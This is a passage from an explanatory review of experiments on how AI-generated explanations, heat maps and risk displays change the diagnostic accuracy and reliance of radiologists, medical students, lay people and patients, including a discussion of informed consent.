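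Weighted by how often the AI was right, the effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or a gain of about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise the average as long as the AI was right more than about 44 percent of the time. Few hospitals would use a system worse than that, so the average favours explanations. But the gains go to patients for whom the AI was already right, and the losses fall on those it got wrong. (The summary of another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, but its table of results has the same 6.3 and 4.9.)

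The effects were much larger when the advice contradicted the student. Students who first favoured a wrong option and then got correct advice put 74.6 percent on the right option without an explanation and 88.4 percent with one. Students who first favoured the right option and then got wrong advice put 35.7 percent on the right option without an explanation and 21.3 percent with one. The explanations made the AI more persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong.

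However, most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, so removing the explanations would leave most of it in place. In the other version of the paper, the students who started out right had put about 80 percent on the right option before they saw the wrong advice. The wrong advice alone lowered that by about 44 percentage points, and adding an explanation lowered it by about another 14.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student puts 30 percent on option B, and the AI then recommends B. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four options, it recommends any particular wrong option 6.75 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

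0.30 × 0.73 ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 0.82

The student should therefore move to 82 percent. If she moves to 90 percent, she is treating the AI as if it were right 84 percent of the time, and a move to 93 percent implies about 88 percent. Khanna and colleagues found that when the advice was correct, students treated the AI on average as if it were right 84 percent of the time without an explanation and 88 percent with one. Even without an explanation, this was 11 points above the AI's actual accuracy, and explanations added about four more.

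A likely cause is that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. If students take fluency as a sign of good advice, they will give every recommendation extra weight. Khanna and colleagues build this assumption into their model of the students' behaviour, and the results are consistent with it. But they didn't measure how convincing the students found each explanation, so the results don't prove the assumption.

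### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from much more experienced people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years in medicine. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

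The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group had no AI, and each of the others had advice from GPT-4 in a different format. The first format was a plain answer with little or no explanation. The second was a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short argument about each. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

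| Advice | Radiologists | How often the advice was right | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw the plain answer, but the uncertainty is large (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). Even the plain answers averaged 63 words and sometimes restated the findings, while the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words.

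The bigger problem is that the groups didn't get equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so one extra correct answer could by itself raise a group's score by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still outperformed the plain answer. But when they looked only at cases in which the AI had been equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6 percent with the plain answer and 95.8 percent with the differential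 diagnosis, which had been the worst format overall.

Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that this second check drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which some radiologists got better advice than others. The experiment is good evidence that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step was worthwhile, though much weaker evidence that radiologists gained from reading the reasoning.

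Spitzer and colleagues also say that the reasoning helped physicians to spot and correct the AI's errors, but this holds only in comparison with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step advice 30.4 percent of the time, and a wrong first diagnosis in a differential 63 to 80 percent of the time. They followed a wrong plain answer 25.0 to 30.6 percent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct, so the reasoning gave no more protection than the plain answer. These percentages rest on few mistakes, since GPT-4 got only four cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning and five with the plain answer.

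When the diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it 94.0 percent of the time if the reasoning contained an error and 90.8 percent of the time if the reasoning was also right. This is another sign that they weren't closely checking the steps, because a reader who tested each one should have been more hesitant about the flawed ones.

The format may still be a good choice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate on these cases than any group of radiologists, so anything that led the radiologists to accept its correct answers more often would have raised their scores. But greater willingness to accept good advice explains the result at least as well as better detection of bad advice does.

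### Text, pictures and the amount of detail

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations and heat maps directly, with advice of the same quality in every format. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's suggestion, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers told them that the suggestions came from four different AI models, but one image classifier produced them all. Its suggestions were right 70 percent of the time.

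Written explanations alone led people to rely too much on the AI. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format. According to a summary by Deep Paper, participants rated text above heat maps for trust, transparency and ease of understanding, so they might not have chosen the combination themselves.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI was right, correct explanations helped participants and poor ones did harm. When it was wrong, correct explanations misled participants into agreeing, while poor ones could alert them to the error. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, gave an explanation the radiologists rated highly, and led participants to make the same mistake. More accurate explanations aren't necessarily safer, because one shadow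 can fit several diseases, so a sentence can describe the X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis.

The kind of visual explanation may also matter. Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with an explanation that either marked the important area of the X-ray or showed a similar earlier case. When the AI was right, physicians were right about 93 percent of the time with the marked area and 85 percent with the similar case. When the AI was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. The experiment compared only these two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether either was better than none.

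More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) had 28 oncologists and radiologists diagnose breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI support, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour and then to a fuller map with confidence scores. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed versions than with the simplest one, found them harder to understand, and didn't trust the AI more. In a larger experiment from 2023, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had drawn up those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't be the reason.

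Ud Din and colleagues think that similar cases and named medical concepts work better than heat maps because they make clinicians compare and deliberate. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Their strongest study of an example-based method measured things like trust and satisfaction in 118 participants who were not medical experts. For prostate scans, they cite two studies of ten clinicians each in which heat maps and similar methods did poorly, and one of seven clinicians in which named concepts did well. With groups that small, the results could easily differ for other reasons.

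### Why the results differ

The medical students in Wuhan followed bad advice more when it came with reasons, while the American radiologists did not. The obvious difference between the two groups is experience, and two other experiments fit that explanation. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, and correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than no explanation. In a dermatology experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), experienced primary care doctors resisted bad advice that misled lay people.

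Among clinicians diagnosing melanoma, those with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) gained slightly more from explanations, though the correlation was only 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy were most accurate when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when an explanation was added.

Knowledge alone doesn't protect people from bad advice. In Wuhan, students who were good at the task but unsure of themselves lost the most when the AI explained wrong advice. Explanations lowered the probability they put on the right answer by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, and raised it by only 3.6 points when the AI was right. Weighted by the AI's accuracy, the two effects roughly cancel out. Weak but confident students gained almost ten points overall, because they had more mistakes to correct. Khanna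 and colleagues formed these groups in an exploratory analysis, so the exact effect sizes may not replicate. Still, it makes sense that people who are right but unsure have the most to lose from a persuasive wrong opinion.

The task also limits how much explanations can help. The radiologists followed about 90 percent of GPT-4's correct plain answers when the accompanying text was also right, which left little room for better reasons to persuade them. The Wuhan students who had first favoured a wrong option had much more room to improve, and explanations helped them a great deal.

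Perhaps the most important difference is whether the reader can check the explanation. A radiologist who reads that an MRI shows a mass behind the right eye can look at the MRI. She can also use her experience of similar cases to judge whether a tumour there would explain the spots on the liver. A student who reads that one drug is safer than another for failing kidneys may be unable to tell whether that is true unless he remembers it from a lecture.

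Checking an explanation doesn't expose every error. In the earlier example of the lung clot diagnosed as pneumonia, a doctor could confirm that the patient had the listed symptoms without discovering that the diagnosis was wrong. A claim that a clot never causes such symptoms would have been more useful to check, because a doctor who knew that was false could have rejected it. None of these experiments deliberately varied how easily clinicians could check the claims, so it is still a guess that this explains the different results, though it fits them better than the idea that written reasons are simply good or bad.

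### Clinicians react differently to the same explanation

Explanations can affect clinicians very differently even when the average effect is small. In the fetal age experiment, explanations reduced the average error from 15.7 to 14.3 days, which could be due to chance, but some of the ten clinicians clearly did worse with them. One clinician agreed with the model on 49 percent of the images when shown only its estimates, and on 98 percent after seeing the explanations. Another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent. Two agreed with the model on every image, both with and without explanations.

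Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians would benefit from explanations. Only the clinicians' opinions afterwards matched the results. Those who said the explanations were helpful had mostly improved, which suggests that they could tell whether the explanations were helping. But a hospital can't use these later opinions to decide in advance who should see explanations. The experiment had only ten participants, so it could also have missed a moderately good predictor.

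Some of the clinicians found the explanations confusing, or noticed that the model didn't judge age the way they would. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally work out fetal age from measurements, not by eye. On average, the clinicians were less willing to use such software in their own practice after the experiment than before.

The melanoma experiment had a similar spread. With explanations, 52 clinicians were more accurate than with AI advice alone, 34 were less accurate and 30 did not change. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since anyone's score varies from one set of photographs to the next. To find out how many clinicians explanations make less accurate, researchers would have to test the same clinicians repeatedly and see whether the same ones keep doing worse.

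### From test cases to patients

Almost all of these experiments used written cases or stored images, which let researchers give everyone the same patient and know the right answer. They can show that an explanation changes a decision about a test case, but not whether the change would affect a real patient. A doctor who wrongly accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia on a ward may correct it the next morning when the antibiotics haven't worked, or a colleague may notice the mistake. She can also examine the patient again or order another test, which a person reading a written case can't do.

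Other differences could make clinicians' decisions worse in real care than in the experiments. The participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and many had nothing else to do. A doctor with six patients waiting may read the first line of an explanation or none of it. The AI in most of these experiments was also wrong in a fifth to a third of cases, which regularly reminded people to be careful. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases, a doctor might see months of good advice and stop checking before the first serious mistake. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learn when to trust explanations or lose interest in them.

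They found only four studies in which clinicians used explanations in real or nearly real care. In one, from 2020, an emergency department added AI predictions with heat maps to chest X-rays from patients who might have COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another, from 2025, clinicians at three centres became significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound when an explainable system assisted them in real time. These results don't contradict each other, because the systems, the diseases and the doctors' need for help all differed. Neither study separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

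Researchers also rarely measure what happens to patients. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues reviewed, four measured patients' outcomes in real care. One of these, a randomised trial of decision-support software for asthma, counted patients' flare-ups. A similar trial could test explanations by giving every clinic the same software and switching on the explanations in half of them. It would need many patients, because explanations that change one decision in fifty will change even fewer outcomes.

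## What do explanations do for patients and the public?

Most patients can't check an AI system's reasons the way a radiologist can. Someone who asks an app about a mole may have only the app's own explanation to help them decide whether to believe its answer.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people with no medical background to decide whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. After a short lesson on the warning signs, each person judged 12 photographs, with and without AI advice. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was always right about ten of the 12, which is close to its normal accuracy.

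Each person saw one of four kinds of output, assigned at random. One group saw only the prediction, meaning the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. The others saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V received the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, and was prompted to explain that diagnosis to a lay person, so it produced supporting reasons even when the diagnosis was wrong.

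People were right 69.7 percent of the time without AI and 75.8 percent with it. The table shows how much each kind of output changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| AI output | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

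The kinds of output that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues saw the same pattern when medical students read an AI's reasons.

The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming. Both the gain and the loss were larger with written reasons than with the bare prediction, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own. The difference between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with written reasons (p = 0.03). These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI gives its two main effects as about 13 and 21, which match the preprint.

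Across the four groups, accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. The AI reduced false alarms but hardly helped people to recognise cancer.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, people gained about 9 to 12 points more from poor written reasons than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar photographs. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether their answers were correct.

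### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Written reasons raised accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, their net effect in percentage points is

13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

With ten right answers in 12, the effect is 11.2 − 3.5, or about 7.7 points. It falls to zero when p is 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61 percent. Below that, people would do better without AI.

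The same calculation for the bare prediction gives a break-even accuracy of about 63 percent. Written reasons add 4.8 points to the prediction's benefit when the AI is right and 6.5 points to its harm when the AI is wrong, so they do worse than the bare prediction when the AI's accuracy is below 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58 percent. At that accuracy, both kinds of output do more harm than good. If these figures held everywhere, any AI accurate enough to be worth showing to lay people would be better with written reasons.

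But they probably don't hold everywhere, because the sizes of the two effects depend on the task. People started out right about 70 percent of the time, so wrong advice could spoil more answers than correct advice could fix. On harder photographs, wrong advice could do less harm and correct advice could help more. People might also stop following an AI if they knew it was wrong 40 percent of the time, though someone using a mole app at home may not find out how often it is wrong.

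The calculation also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people worry about at home. An app could be well above 61 percent accurate on those moles just by calling nearly all of them harmless, and still be dangerous because it was missing melanomas.

### The same explanations for doctors and students

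Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians, who averaged six years in practice, looked at photographs of rashes and other skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79 percent of cases. Without its advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

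The physicians gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points), the reverse of the lay results. But the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that adding written reasons makes the prediction less useful to doctors.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever output they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, but a simpler explanation for part of this is that the physicians initially got only one case in nine right, so they had few right answers to lose. If they were initially about as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, following it every time would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only about 11 percentage points.

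Better evidence on the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more. A larger share of them were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting answers right only when the AI was right. This measure is imperfect, because a student who didn't know the diseases would count as deferential without having followed the AI.

The physicians' caution also led them to miss correct diagnoses. With AI advice, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, but it would have been right about four times out of five if they had copied the AI.

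Both experiments also varied whether participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, or saw the AI's first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by about 8 percentage points, though that difference may be due to chance. Among physicians who read written reasons, it raised the deferential share by 19 points.

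### Why written reasons persuade

Xu and colleagues think written reasons persuade lay people partly because they are easy to understand. Readers have to work out what the coloured patch on a heat map means, and they have to compare similar photographs with the mole, but they can simply read a list of reasons.

The reasons an AI gives can also change what people see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone who looks at the mole again after reading this will probably find a mismatch, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

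The researchers' instructions may have made the text more persuasive than it had to be. They told GPT-4V to list only reasons it was certain of and to write nothing else, so readers saw no doubts and no evidence for the other diagnosis.

Reasoning models also show readers what looks like thinking. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this leads people to defer to an AI in two stages. In its chain of thought, a model may seem to make an assumption, reconsider it and change its mind. This resembles human reasoning, so readers come to see the system as something that understands and can judge. But that isn't enough to make them follow it, because people know many others who can think but whom they would never ask to calculate a drug dose.

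Readers must also believe that the system knows better than they do. Lack and colleagues point out that people have long thought of machines as precise and objective, and a chatbot seems to have human understanding as well. Someone who believes it has both may let the AI's opinion replace their own weighing of the evidence, when it should only add to it. They may also assume that a system that is good at one task, such as finding pneumonia on chest scans, is good at diagnosis in general.

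This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but Lack and colleagues cite some experiments consistent with it. In one, participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some of them concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, by Yifan Ding and colleagues, apparent support for a chatbot's answer raised trust even when the content of that support was random.

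In the mole experiment, GPT-4V's explanations had the largest effects even though they were plain bullet points with no reconsidering. This suggests that an explanation doesn't need to display thinking to affect people. Giving them a reason they can match to something they see may be enough.

Lay people also have trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. Afolabi and colleagues had ten lay people and five physicians rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to typical patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three chatbots about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated most accurate and complete tended to be the ones lay people found hardest to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence, but the pattern would be a problem for anyone who improves chatbots by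 asking the public which answers they like.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking AI models for their reasons. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the lay people who read written reasons improved the most overall. The advice is easier to defend when the AI is often wrong or when one mistake could be fatal.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

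An AI can assess a mole largely from a photograph, but many health questions begin with a person describing how they feel. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well AI works with such descriptions in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten invented situations, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered.

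The researchers randomly assigned participants either to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full written situations directly to the LLMs.

| How often someone named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
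|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM, given the full situation | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The LLM, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using LLMs. People using LLMs chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. The LLMs alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time on average.

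The first drop in the table happened partly because participants left out relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The LLMs also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

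The second drop happened after the LLM had already mentioned a relevant condition. The LLMs suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". However, participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and some may have absorbed more than they wrote down.

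The trial by Bean and colleagues shows that an LLM's explanation can be medically sound but address the wrong problem when the person leaves out a key symptom. The trial didn't compare answers with and without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three models are now far behind the best ones. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. But the old models could already name a relevant condition at least nine times in ten when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much. Tests without human users can also overestimate how well real people will do. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the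 real people did.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models judged, on their own, how urgently patients needed care. Their answers were acceptable in 79 to 84 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers presented the question. In four clear emergencies, however, 17 to 50 percent of their answers weren't urgent enough, again depending on the format. A patient with chest pain who is typing on a phone won't think about the format of the question.

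Many people now ask AI about their health. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which one in six adults consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month. DHInsights cites a more recent KFF poll in which one in three people used AI for advice on physical or mental health. The two polls seem to have asked different questions, so the figures don't measure growth exactly. Heavier users in the recent poll were more likely to trust what the AI told them.

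### What people take from a risk estimate

Some health tools give patients a number instead of a diagnosis. To understand "your risk is 20 percent", a patient has to know what outcome the risk refers to, what period it covers, and how it compares with other people's.

Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, watched 15 people use a tool that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. The tool showed a person's risk next to the population average, with a chart of the factors behind the estimate. Users could change the age, weight and smoking status to see how the risk changed. Some participants couldn't tell whether the percentage meant the person had diabetes now or might get it later. One asked whether the estimate covered the next ten years or a lifetime, and another didn't know that "T2D" stood for type 2 diabetes.

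The what-if controls caused a different problem. When some participants lowered the weight, the predicted risk went up. The tool changed the weight but not linked measurements such as cholesterol, so the model may have been given combinations unlike any real patient in its training data. Anyone who believed the result could have decided that losing weight was bad for them.

But the participants knew that excess weight is linked to diabetes, so they trusted the tool less, and one said, "Is that true? I'm probably gonna look it up now." Lay people who know something about the subject can check an AI's reasons much as a doctor does, and they are more likely to know about weight and diabetes than about the border of a mole.

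Participants also tended to understand the tool better than they thought. Ngai and colleagues compared nine people's ratings of their own understanding with scores based on their interview answers. Six did better than they had expected on the main display, and eight did on the effects of changing the inputs. Rozenblit and Keil found the opposite with zips and can openers, where people overestimated their understanding. However, the comparison covered only nine people, most of the 15 participants had a background in science or technology, and they were looking at sample data, not their own results. A worried patient with less education might do much worse.

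Even people who read a number correctly may not act on it. Ngai and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which people looked at their risk figures and remembered them to some extent, but mostly kept their existing beliefs. Wording also affects people's decisions. A drug that cuts someone's risk from 2 percent to 1 percent both halves the risk and helps one person in 100. A review that Ngai and colleagues cite found that people agree to treatment more readily when they hear the relative figure ("halves the risk"). It also found that people generally preferred bar charts but understood tables and pictographs (rows of small symbols) better.

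An AI system's accuracy is even easier to misunderstand. Suppose ten of every 1,000 moles people show an app are melanomas, and the app detects 90 percent of melanomas and correctly clears 90 percent of harmless moles.

| | App says melanoma | App says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless mole | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

If a patient is told that the app is "90 percent accurate" and that it flagged her mole, she could easily think she has a 90 percent chance of cancer. Her chance is about 8 percent, because only nine of the 108 flagged moles are melanomas. She needs to be told, "Of every 12 people who get this result, about one has melanoma." A list of the app's reasons could not replace that information.

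### What a patient needs to know to consent

Patients can give informed consent only if they understand what they are agreeing to. A clinic that uses AI could tell patients that it does, what role the AI has, how often it is wrong, what the alternatives are, and why it produced their result. Whether patients have a legal right to this information is a separate question.

Brown and Yamoah argue that patients should be told more. In their view, software that analyses a patient's data and produces a diagnosis is performing a medical act, so the right to know about it, refuse it or ask for human review follows from ordinary principles of consent. They are most concerned about systems whose results staff act on without a clinician checking them. Responsibility usually lies with whoever makes the decision, and in these systems it is unclear who that is. Their examples include eye screening for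 people with diabetes in Zambia and phone chatbots in Ghana that advise people whether to see a doctor. They also argue that a patient's protection shouldn't depend on guessing correctly that AI is involved, though some users may do so.

There are reasonable arguments for telling patients less. Doctors don't usually describe the software inside a scanner or a blood analyser, and few people would say this makes consent invalid. Patients can take in only so much, and explaining the software leaves less time to explain the risks of the operation. A bare notice that "AI was used" might even put someone off a test that is better than the alternative. In the experiments by Cadario and colleagues, people felt they understood an algorithm less well than a dermatologist and were less willing to use it.

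These arguments are strongest when the AI has a small role. If a radiologist reads every scan and software provides a second check, most patients would do nothing differently if they knew about the software. But if software alone determines who is sent home, the patient may be the only person left who could notice a mistake, for example because she is still coughing three weeks later. She can only do so if she knows that the result came from software and that the software is sometimes wrong.

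Patients should hear about a system's error rate and the alternatives to it together. A patient in Tanzania who hears that tuberculosis software misses some cases may want a radiologist to read her X-ray, but there may not be one. If her choice is between the software and no reading, the error rate alone could frighten her away from a useful test. Brown and Yamoah want patients always to be able to get a human decision. This would be expensive where specialists are scarce, and a clinic that promised it without the staff to provide it would be misleading its patients.

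The reasons for a particular result are the most disputed item on the list. Lack and colleagues report that some ethicists think informed consent requires knowing the steps by which an AI reached its output. They contrast this view with that of the philosopher Alex John London, who compares AI with drugs. Doctors don't always know how a drug works, but they prescribe it because good studies show that it helps certain kinds of patients. By the same reasoning, a patient deciding whether to accept an AI tool needs evidence that it works and some idea of when it fails. An explanation that may not reflect how the tool reached its result could leave her less well informed than no explanation.

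London's argument is convincing for the decision to use the tool, which patients usually make before there is a result to explain. It is less complete once there is a result, because the patient then wants to know whether the tool has made a mistake about her, and a study shows only how well it works for a group. Sometimes she is the best person to check. If the software counted her as a smoker because of an error in her records, she would spot this at once, provided the clinic told her which facts the software had used. The clinic can tell her this without being able to explain how the model weighed those facts.

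The patient also has to decide about treatment, and she needs her doctor's reasons to do so. If the doctor would recommend removing the mole based on her own examination, the software's result doesn't add much. If the doctor thought the mole looked harmless and changed her mind only because of the software, the patient should hear that before she agrees to an operation, since she might want a second opinion.

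## Which ways of presenting AI advice help people catch its errors?

A doctor who gets a recommendation from software can accept it, check it, or ignore it and work the case out alone. Accepting takes almost no effort. If checking takes as long as starting from scratch, busy people will often accept the recommendation, whether or not it comes with an explanation. So an explanation should reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) when it makes checking much easier.

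### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). People recruited online had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

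On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted, probably because tracing a route is far less work than solving a maze that size. When the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

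In a small exploratory test, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the AI's suggested route through a maze blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. This method has limited practical use, because a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could look for another route instead, and medical software usually can't mark its own mistakes.

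Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether a person with an AI did better than either alone, which is a demanding standard. In five cases the explanation let people verify the answer, for example by quoting a passage that contained the answer to a factual question, and all five met the standard. Most of the other 24 explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. Only three of those met the standard, and in all three cases people had also met it with just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

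The pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. But in the maze experiments, researchers deliberately varied how much effort checking took, and the results fit the same pattern.

If people can recognise right answers at once, even a poor AI system can help. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. She accepts the AI's right answers and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent.

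*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of a customised GPT-4, includes a medical claim that passes this test. The AI said a patient had a fever. The clinician corrected the AI after one glance at the case notes, which gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C).

Some software recommends a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and lists the measurements behind its recommendation. Fok and Weld count a study of such advice among the cases where an explanation fails to help people check the AI's answer. A doctor can confirm that the patient's blood pressure is low, but the list doesn't show whether the recommended treatment is better than the alternatives, so she still has to work that out.

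Even the fever check refuted only one claim and didn't settle the diagnosis. Suppose an AI recommends one of three maze exits as the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the route to that exit wouldn't help people much in checking the answer, because they would also need the routes to the other two. Diagnosis is often like this, since the doctor has to decide which of several diseases fits best.

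### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) kept the AI's explanation the same and varied when people saw it. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary design, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three other designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it, depending on the design.

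The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait, or click | 57% | 27% |

The three designs did about equally well. They more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite wrong advice, but people with no AI did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent, so the designs helped people catch more errors but also led them to reject some good advice.

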